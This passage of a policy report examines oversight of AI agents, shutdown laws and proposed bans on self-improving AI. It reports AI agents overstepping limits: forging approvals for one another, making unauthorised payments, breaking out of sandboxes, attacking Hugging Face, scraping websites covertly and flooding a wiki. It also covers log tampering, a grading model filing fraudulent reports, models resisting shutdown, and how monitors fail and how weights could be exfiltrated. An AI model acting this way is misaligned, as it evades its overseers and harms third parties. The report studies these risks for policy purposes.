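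One common proposal would require an agent to get a person's approval before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, paying someone or sending a message outside the company. It would not need approval for actions that staff can easily undo. During a long task, the agent would send a request explaining the action and its likely effects, then continue with other work until someone replied. If nobody replied, it would not take the action.

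Agents must not be able to forge these approvals. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because it doubted it should run unauthorised code there. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An approval system therefore needs a channel that only people can write to. Each approval should also cover one specific action and expire after a set time.

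Limits on time, spending and permissions restrict what an agent can do between approvals. They work best when separate software enforces them, because a model may ignore its instructions. They also have to cover other people's resources. In June, an OpenAI model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not find out until September. A spending limit on OpenAI's own accounts would not have prevented this. OpenAI would also have had to block the model from using any password, key or wallet that a responsible person had not issued.

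Developers usually run risky tasks in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's agents ran in sandboxes, but many of these shared a service for installing software, which the agents used to reach one another and the internet. Developers therefore need to test a sandbox together with everything it connects to. OpenAI also found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Companies could often use such safeguards internally with little downside. When they need to remove the safeguards to measure a model's full hacking ability, they can compensate by isolating the model more strictly.

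Logs let people reconstruct what happened. A useful log records the original instructions, each action, and who gave each approval. The agent must not be able to edit it, as the attempted tampering at OpenAI shows. Someone also has to read it. OpenAI could eventually explain the cryptocurrency payment because it had recorded the model's reasoning, but by then almost three months had passed.

An agent identifier is a code that an agent presents to other computer systems and that is linked to a responsible person or company. It would help outsiders who notice strange activity but do not know whom to contact. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, an AI research lab, found agents misusing US government websites but could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI. The identifier would not have to reveal anyone's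 name publicly, since a registry could hold the name and release it after an incident.

An agent that is evading controls may not present its identifier. An investigation by the firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI agents had accessed data from 55 websites and tried to route some requests through third-party services (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). The operator's network could attach identifiers automatically, but this would fail if the agent escaped that network. Websites could also refuse agents without identifiers, although they would need a reliable way to tell agents from people.

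### One task from start to finish

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to move two million customer records to a new storage provider between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday.

1. **Friday afternoon.** The database manager signs as the person responsible, and a colleague agrees to cover the nights. The agent gets an identifier and a budget of $2,000. It can read the old database and write to the new one, but it cannot delete records or send email. All its permissions expire on Monday at 8 a.m.
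2. **Friday night.** The agent copies the records in 200 batches of 10,000. A separate program checks that each batch is complete and writes the result to a log. No approval is necessary, because staff can delete the new copy and start again.
3. **Saturday.** After 150 batches, the agent has spent $1,600. At that rate, the job will cost about $2,133, so the agent asks for another $200. The manager checks the calculation and agrees.
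4. **Sunday, 3 a.m.** The agent cannot open 4,000 of the records. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, but its permissions do not include that password. The system blocks its use and alerts the colleague on call, while the agent carries on with the other records. The colleague unlocks the 4,000 records in the morning.
5. **Monday, 7 a.m.** The agent asks to switch the website to the new database and delete the old one. The manager approves the switch, which staff can reverse, but keeps the old database for 30 days.
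6. **Tuesday.** A customer sees a stranger's address in her account. The log shows that the agent mixed up the addresses in batch 117. The checking program had missed this because it only counted records. Staff use the old database to correct the error within hours.

Only four matters needed a person's attention in 62 hours. The rules made the mistake reversible and traceable, though they did not prevent it. The retailer would have to answer to its customers, and might recover some of its losses from the agent's developer if the software was defective. The manager would have to explain to the retailer why such a weak check seemed enough.

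### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, so Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action.

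Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These organisations must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short. OpenAI's disclosure page, which the company created only after the July break-in, lists incidents going back to January.

These duties cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An agent that writes code or runs experiments would usually fall outside them, even if it could do serious damage. The EU has postponed the duties until at least December 2027.

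Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before it starts, giving it an identity linked to a person or organisation, and requiring human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also asks organisations to check whether their human oversight is effective. The framework is voluntary, but it fits the retailer's arrangements more closely than Article 14 does.

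US work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and a centre within NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control their access and trace their actions. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they could become important if courts and insurers started to treat them as the normal level of care.

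### Approvals given by habit

People often approve requests from machines without much thought. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine, but a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may easily approve a dangerous one.

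Older research suggests that people overseeing automated systems may miss problems or dismiss warnings. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Students with a usually reliable computer aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without the aid noticed 97% of the same problems. In the hospital studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of automated drug safety alerts. Doctors learned to ignore the alerts partly because many were unhelpful.

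Fewer, better-chosen approval requests could help. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and seemed to be replacing routine approvals with closer attention to things that looked wrong. This is encouraging for tasks someone is watching, but less so for tasks that run overnight.

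A company could also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should reject. If reviewers approved many of these, the company would know that its approval process provided little protection.

### Reviewers slower than agents

Even an attentive reviewer may be too slow. According to the complaint, the attacker took about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. If each action took a minute to check, five people would have to work around the clock to keep up. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, agents acting at that speed could take about 150 more actions while staff decided whether an alert was false.

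Companies therefore use AI to monitor AI. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). AI monitors are fast and can find problems that people miss. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that one such system at OpenAI found every incident that staff had reported, and some they had not.

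According to the same article, less than 0.1% of agent activity falls outside that system's coverage. But that figure was for internal coding agents, and the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack had no such monitoring. A tiny gap in coverage can matter a lot if it contains the most dangerous work. Monitors can also misbehave. In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. For the most serious actions, making the agent wait is safer than relying on a monitor to catch it in time.

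### Harm spread across many agents

Rules for individual agents can fail when many agents act together. Suppose a company lets each agent make 10 requests a minute to an outside website. One agent would cause no trouble, but 1,200 could make 12,000 requests a minute and overwhelm a small site. Limits on spending and permissions have the same weakness, so they should apply both to each agent and to the combined total for all the agents a company or project runs at once.

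Incident reporting has a similar gap. Before September, researchers found that agents had left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category. No single post did much harm, but when agents communicate or gain access without permission on a large scale, it can be an early sign of something worse, so a better rule would require companies to report that too.

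### Who should be liable?

An incident at Meta shows how responsibility can become unclear. An engineer asked an internal agent for help with a colleague's question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without waiting for approval, according to the blog Virtual Uncle (2026). Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Futurism's *Panic Stations*, said the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer who acted on it should have known better or made other checks. But whoever allowed the agent to post without approval also contributed to the exposure.

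Naming one responsible person can make that person a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators criticised both the driver and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

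A fairer arrangement would make the company liable for the harm and the named person responsible for specific duties, such as setting permissions and answering alerts. That person would need enough time to do the job and the authority to refuse a deployment. If the company put one manager nominally in charge of 1,000 agents, it should have to answer for that decision.

Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, cover software and do not require proof of carelessness. But they compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face would need another legal basis for a claim.

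Insurance could ensure there is money to compensate victims, and insurers could charge less to companies with good logs and tight permissions. But insurers may struggle to set prices, because they have little data on past losses and one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. A law that required insurance might therefore keep some companies from using agents, unless it limited the required cover or the government shared the largest losses.

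### The cost of stopping useful work

Every approval can delay a task. If an agent asks for 12 approvals over a weekend and waits an average of four hours for each, it could lose 48 hours. The delay is shorter if the agent can do other work while it waits, or if someone is on call. A company might accept the delay to protect its customer records, but not when the agent is tidying up a test database.

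Another problem is false alarms. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that its monitoring can stop an agent but may also miss problems or flag legitimate work. Suppose a company runs a million tasks, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of those but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The monitor would produce about 5,000 false alerts, and only about one alert in 57 would be real. Staff would soon learn to expect false alarms and approve flagged work out of habit.

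The best response to an alert therefore depends on what the agent is doing. A monitor could withdraw an agent's internet access or its permission to make payments while letting it continue with harmless work. This would cost companies much less than stopping the whole task, so they could do it at the first sign of trouble. If the agent had already copied itself elsewhere or obtained other credentials, this would not be enough, and someone would have to decide whether to shut down much more.

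## Can a running system be shut down, and who should decide?

A shutdown requirement is a legal duty to be able to stop a model, an agent or a computing workload, and to do so when specified conditions are met. Politicians usually call it a "kill switch", but stopping a model may take more than a single button, because a model is a large file that can run on thousands of machines at once, and several organisations may control those machines.

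### What a shutdown can stop

A shutdown can mean anything from ending one agent's task to recalling every copy of a model. The table gives rough times, measured from the decision to act, which may come long after the trouble begins.

| What stops | Who can stop it | How quickly | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent's task** | Whoever runs the agent | Seconds | Other agents, and any programs the agent left on other computers |
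| **Use of a model** | The developer, and any cloud provider that offers the model | Minutes to hours | Research inside the company, unless the shutdown covers internal use |
| **A training run** | The developer or the data-centre operator | Minutes | Existing models and small experiments |
| **A data centre's workload** | The operator | Minutes if it can pick out the right jobs; otherwise it may have to stop everything | Work in other data centres |
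| **Copies held by others** | Each person who has one | Days at best | Every copy that nobody can trace |

Most of these shutdowns are easy to reverse. Developers regularly save a model's parameters during training, so if they save every hour, they lose at most an hour of progress in a sudden stop, plus the time their chips sit idle.

A developer can often stop an agent even after it has broken into another company's server. The server carries out the agent's commands, but the model that generates them usually runs on the developer's chips, so the developer can stop the agent by refusing to run the model. This fails if the agent, or a thief, has copied the model's parameters to other machines.

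### From SB 1047 to the proposals of 2026

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a covered model, according to the summary in Legiplex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, and also stopping the model and any modified versions, but only if the developer controlled them. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to cut off a customer's training run or model. Developers would have set the conditions for a shutdown in their own safety protocols.

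Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems regardless of risk, according to R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no shutdown requirement.

Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside systems. The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). It did not require companies to build one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Five days after issuing the order, Newsom named in a press release the experts who would advise the agencies (*Governor Newsom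 announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

The agencies' report, released on 18 November, recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they could shut those systems down. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

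These are still only recommendations. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its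 developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Reuters, 2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system that a company offers to others would be covered only if it also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day, rising to $20 million if a company defied an emergency order. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its current session ends, but it is still in committee.

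The bill is poorly suited to self-improving AI. It covers systems that companies offer to third parties, so it could miss a model that only a company's own researchers use. It also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model and which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The revenue test could cause another gap. If each new model counts as a separate system, a model released this year would have no revenue from last year, and its developer might replace it before the law applied to it.

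Legislators could fix these problems by covering internal models and testing, and by basing the revenue test on the whole company. A separate House bill from Ro Khanna would add criminal penalties for disabling shutdown controls.

### Pausing research without closing the data centre

Withdrawing a model from the public does not stop a company from using it to build the next one. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments, AI companies and data-centre operators develop ways to pause specific research workloads. They cite *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which examines how governments could use control over chips to enforce AI rules.

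A data centre uses software called a scheduler to assign chips to jobs. The operator can usually see which customer owns a job, how many chips it uses and how much data it sends, but may not know whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. The company would therefore have to label its jobs in advance, for example as customer service, safety research, experiments or training. A pause could then work like this:

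1. The company or a government agency sends the operator a signed order listing the kinds of job to pause.
2. The operator cuts those jobs off from the internet, so that agents cannot copy anything out in the meantime.
3. The scheduler saves each job's progress and stops it.
4. The operator keeps the logs and checks that power use and network traffic have fallen as expected.

As with a research compute cap, a company could mislabel its research as customer service. Besides relying on auditors, the operator could look for suspicious patterns. For example, customer demand usually rises and falls during the day, while a large training run uses its chips fairly steadily. The order would also have to reach every data centre at about the same time, or the company might move the work elsewhere.

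A frontier company could afford a short pause. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for three days costs $14.4 million. Defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act for the same three days could cost $60 million. A company that feared losing its lead might still defy the order, so it matters that the operator can carry it out without the developer's help.

This protection disappears when the developer owns the data centre, as Google often does. Sastry and colleagues discuss a stronger option, in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run before the chips could carry it out. The chips would need security features that even their owner could not disable.

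### What an emergency plan has to settle

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including a loss of control. Such a plan has to specify what triggers a shutdown, who can order it, how long it lasts, how a company can appeal, and what has to happen before the system restarts.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. One possible measure is the amount of damage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a catastrophe as causing at least billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. This threshold is useful for deciding which dangers to plan for, but a shutdown order that waited for that much damage would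 come far too late. Better triggers would be events that people can observe earlier, such as an agent copying model parameters to an outside address, tampering with its logs or running on chips that nobody assigned to it.

A company's own staff should usually act first, because they will often see the problem before officials do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that both technical staff and leaders be able to start an emergency pause. An engineer could then stop a dangerous job at night without seeking approval from an executive who might worry about the cost. The government would step in if the company refused or could not act, as California's agencies recommend. It would need technical experts on call at all hours and an agreement on whether state or federal officials take charge. California might be able to give orders to a company in San Francisco, for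 instance, but struggle to enforce them against a data-centre operator in Texas.

A time limit would prevent an emergency order from becoming a permanent ban without proper debate. An order could expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Some investigations would need an extension. The outside review of the Hugging Face incident, for example, took six days. Each extension could require stronger evidence than the last.

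A company should be able to appeal a shutdown order quickly, but the system should stay off until the court decides. If an appeal automatically suspended the order, the order would be useless against a danger that could spread within hours. The government could compensate a company for an unjustified shutdown, which would be fairer to the company but might make officials too reluctant to act.

The conditions for restarting a system matter as much as those for stopping it. OpenAI resumed testing after the July outage, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Before restarting, a plan should require the company to find the cause, replace any passwords the agents may have obtained and check for programs they left behind. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require a safety case before development moves to its next stage. Restarts could require one too, with a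 short version after a minor fault and a full one after a serious loss of control.

Companies and officials also need to practise shutting systems down. A drill might reveal that half the computing jobs have no labels, or that the only person with the right password is away.

### Would the machine let people switch it off?

In some experiments, language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to study when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

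In the game, a machine is considering an action but does not know whether the action would be good for the person overseeing it. The machine's only goal is to benefit that person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer, which means letting the person decide whether to allow the action or switch the machine off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

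- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the person knows whether the action is good, because they will allow it if it is and switch the machine off if it isn't.

Deferring is best because the person has information the machine lacks. The benefit shrinks as the machine becomes more certain that the action is good. The last column of the table shows how often the person would have to decide wrongly before deferring stopped being worthwhile.

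| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who is always right | Gain over the best alternative | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

In the first row, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

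which reaches zero when e is about 43%. Above that error rate, the machine would do better to switch itself off. In the other two rows, it would do better to act without asking.

Reviewers' mistakes are a problem for automated AI research, in which people may have to judge work they barely understand. A machine that was 99% sure of its plan would have a reason to bypass a reviewer who was wrong more than 2% of the time. A machine that was wrongly certain of its plan would have no reason to defer, even if the reviewer was about to prevent a disaster.

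The game assumes that the machine wants to benefit the person, which developers cannot yet guarantee. A machine with a different goal might gain nothing by deferring to the person, however uncertain it was about what the person wanted. The game therefore supports designing AI systems to remain uncertain about what people want, but it doesn't justify relying on them to cooperate. Separate software should still enforce a shutdown.

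### Copies that nobody can recall

If an AI system has already copied itself elsewhere, shutting down the original may achieve little. Developers can make copying much slower by limiting how fast data can leave a research cluster. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 27 minutes at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at one megabit per second. An agent might compress the file or find another way out, but staff would have more time to notice. A stolen copy would also need several expensive chips to run, so cloud providers could look for it.

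Open-weight models are harder to shut down because their developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. RAND notes that people can use and modify such models without anyone monitoring them. Websites could remove the files and cloud providers could refuse to run them. But anyone with a copy and suitable chips could still run the model, so in practice it can be stopped only before its release.

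Critics can argue that a shutdown law would burden companies that keep control of their models while missing the models that nobody can stop. Supporters can reply that the most capable models are usually closed. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Shutting down a dangerous closed model could therefore give other people a few months to prepare before an open model had similar abilities. That would be useful for fixing software flaws but is probably too little time to build vaccine factories.

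### Essential services and false alarms

Hospitals, banks and power companies may come to depend on a model, so a sudden shutdown could cause serious harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider, when carrying out a shutdown, whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that had prepared could switch customers to an older model, or slow the dangerous one and keep only essential services running. Hospitals could also practise working without the model. Pausing internal research is much less disruptive, because customers can keep using the existing models.

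The cost of a shutdown also determines how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose an uncontrolled system would cause $5 billion of damage and a shutdown would prevent all of it. The three-day research pause, which costs $14.4 million, is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above about 0.3%. Cutting off a popular service might cost $500 million, so the chance would have to be above 10%. If a shutdown would prevent only half the damage, both thresholds double.

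An emergency plan should therefore allow a quick, narrow pause on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for shutting down a public service. Officials would still have to estimate the probabilities, and repeated false alarms could make everyone slower to respond to a real emergency.

### Warning signs that come too late

A government order can only help if someone notices the danger in time. OpenAI's security alert came about six days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended. Even a company that noticed such an attack immediately could report it long after the damage was done and still meet a 15-day deadline. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would be better, but an attack can do a lot of damage in two days.

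Better monitoring would help, but RAND warns that models may behave differently in testing, and that outside evaluators do little to check developers' monitoring. Some shutdowns should therefore be automatic. For example, a company could set its research agents to stop every week unless a named person reviewed their work and renewed their permission to run. Nobody would have to notice a problem first, though people might renew the permission out of habit.

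Automatic stops would not prevent a disaster that unfolded in a few hours. To prevent one, companies would need to isolate dangerous systems before running them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research systems to run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet.

### Abuse of the power

A government that can shut down dangerous AI can also shut down a company for criticising it, or delay every developer except one it favours. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other senior officials, but all three work for the president, so this would do little to prevent political abuse. A hacker who stole the credentials for a remote shutdown system could also disable services across the country.

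Legislators could make an emergency shutdown power harder to misuse without making it useless. The law could require two separate organisations to approve each shutdown order, which would make it harder for one corrupt official or one stolen password to cause harm. It could require the government to give a judge its evidence within a day and to publish its reasons once this was safe. It could also limit emergency orders to the affected model or workload, so that officials could not use one incident to close a whole company.

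Some of these safeguards would slow the response. If the second organisation took six hours to answer, the agents could keep working in the meantime. One solution is to let one authorised person order a brief, narrow pause, but require further approval to extend or widen it. Governments already have cruder ways to stop a model, such as the export controls that the Trump administration used against Anthropic. A shutdown law with clear limits could give companies more protection than they have now, but only if it also restricted the use of those older powers for the same purpose.

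## Should self-improvement be banned until it is shown to be safe?

Some lawmakers would rather forbid self-improving AI in advance than rely on shutting it down in an emergency. Between September and December 2026, members of Congress and a California state senator announced bills that would ban or pause it, at least until the government sets safety rules. None of these bills has become law. A ban could cover almost nothing or almost everything that frontier companies do, depending on how a court read the word "self-improvement".

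### What the bills would forbid

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, outlined the Human Control Over AI Act in late September. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that, "on their own", alter their main goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. The ban would stay until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity.

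The agency would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging, containment or shutdown controls would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna drew on talks with the AI safety nonprofits METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. He had not yet introduced the bill on 29 September, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The reported outline does not define "recursively self-improve".

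Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have published the full text of a different bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) calls the "corporate death penalty".

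In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill on 7 December that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Senator Becker's bill, introduced the same day, would instead slow self-improvement with caps and waiting periods. Another McNerney measure would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously, using evaluators established under an earlier bill, probably SB 813. *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety.

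### From a scientists' red line to a legal ban

A red line is a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed one for self-improvement in Beijing in March 2024. Later researchers quote a short version: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The original also required human assistance and covered AI systems that create new ones of similar or greater ability.

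The Beijing scientists did not specify who had to approve. Approval from an engineer at the company could satisfy the rule, even if the company was rushing to beat a competitor. Khanna's bill would give the decision to a federal agency.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a less direct approach, a moratorium on data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents it as a pause in AI development. The moratorium would limit the supply of computing power, but companies could still use AI to improve their software, running it on the chips they already had.

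*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) urges countries to press companies to "immediately limit" the use of self-improvement until research has made it safe. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Brakel was responding in September to a joint statement by heads of state, and credited the same demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. This position is weaker than Khanna's because a limit could allow some self-improvement to continue.

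### Testing the definition on five activities

The table applies four possible definitions of self-improvement to five kinds of work. The first three are already common at frontier companies.

| Activity | A model changes itself | AI improves AI without people taking part | AI improves AI without explicit human approval | Any use of AI to improve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI speeds up the code that runs on AI chips** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if someone approves the code | Forbidden |
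| **AI filters training data** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if someone approves the method | Forbidden |
| **Agents run experiments that people chose** | Allowed, unless an experiment alters the agents | Allowed | Allowed if choosing the experiment counts as approval | Forbidden |
| **AI designs a successor and people approve it** | Allowed | Unclear, because approval may or may not count as taking part | Allowed | Forbidden |
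| **AI designs and trains a successor alone** | Allowed if the successor is a separate model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the first and most literal definition, a company could hand its entire research process to AI, as long as each model built a new one instead of altering itself. Companies ordinarily build each new model as a separate system, so the law would miss the main danger. The Beijing statement avoided this problem by explicitly mentioning new systems.

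The last definition would forbid routine engineering. If AI makes training code 10% faster, the company gets about as much extra training as it would from 10% more chips, which clearly improves its models. But ordinary compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, also search automatically for faster versions, so a law would have to distinguish them from AI that speeds up code. The same definition would also forbid work meant to make AI safer. A company could not use AI to remove weapons recipes from its training data, and Anthropic could not have run its trial in which agents studied how weaker models could supervise stronger ones.

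The two middle definitions are closer to what most supporters of a ban seem to want, but under them, what is banned depends heavily on whether a person has signed off. In the fourth activity, AI might choose the architecture, write the code and plan the training run, and an executive might then approve 300 pages of design after reading a two-page summary. The fifth activity could be identical except for the approval. For the approval to be a meaningful difference, legislators would have to specify what the approver must understand, perhaps by requiring the comprehension audits described earlier.

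Khanna's reported wording fits at least three of the four definitions. The phrase "on their own" clearly applies to a model that changes its objectives or controls, but it is unclear whether it also applies to recursive self-improvement. If it does, the ban would cover little more than the fifth activity; otherwise, the ban could cover all five.

The word "recursive" is also hard to apply, because it describes a series of improvements that build on each other. Suppose model A helps build model B, which then helps build model C. An inspector who looked only at the work on B might see an ordinary use of AI. A ban on models rather than activities would also have to specify whether it covers the model that did the research or the model that resulted from it.

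The part of Khanna's bill about objectives and controls is easier to apply, since a company can record who changed a shutdown setting. But the law should cover evading controls as well as changing them. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July partly by misusing a shared service for installing software, and a lawyer could argue that they had evaded their containment without changing it.

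Sanders and Casar also treat self-modification as a sign of danger, but reports differ on what their bill would do about it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to modify their own functions. Stan reports that the bill's official summary lists this ability as a warning sign. The difference matters because many agents can already write themselves a new tool or save instructions for later. A ban might make those agents illegal, while a warning sign would only lead officials to examine them.

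Their pause on training avoids having to define self-improvement. At a frontier company, it would stop all five activities for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, whether or not AI was used. GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about twice that much compute. The rule is therefore fairly easy to apply but extremely broad. Below the threshold, a company could still legally let AI improve a model without any human involvement.

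### What 25 researchers thought

The difficulty of defining self-improvement also came up in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with AI researchers from August and September 2025. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were in academia, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews covered how AI might automate research, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and rules the researchers expected.

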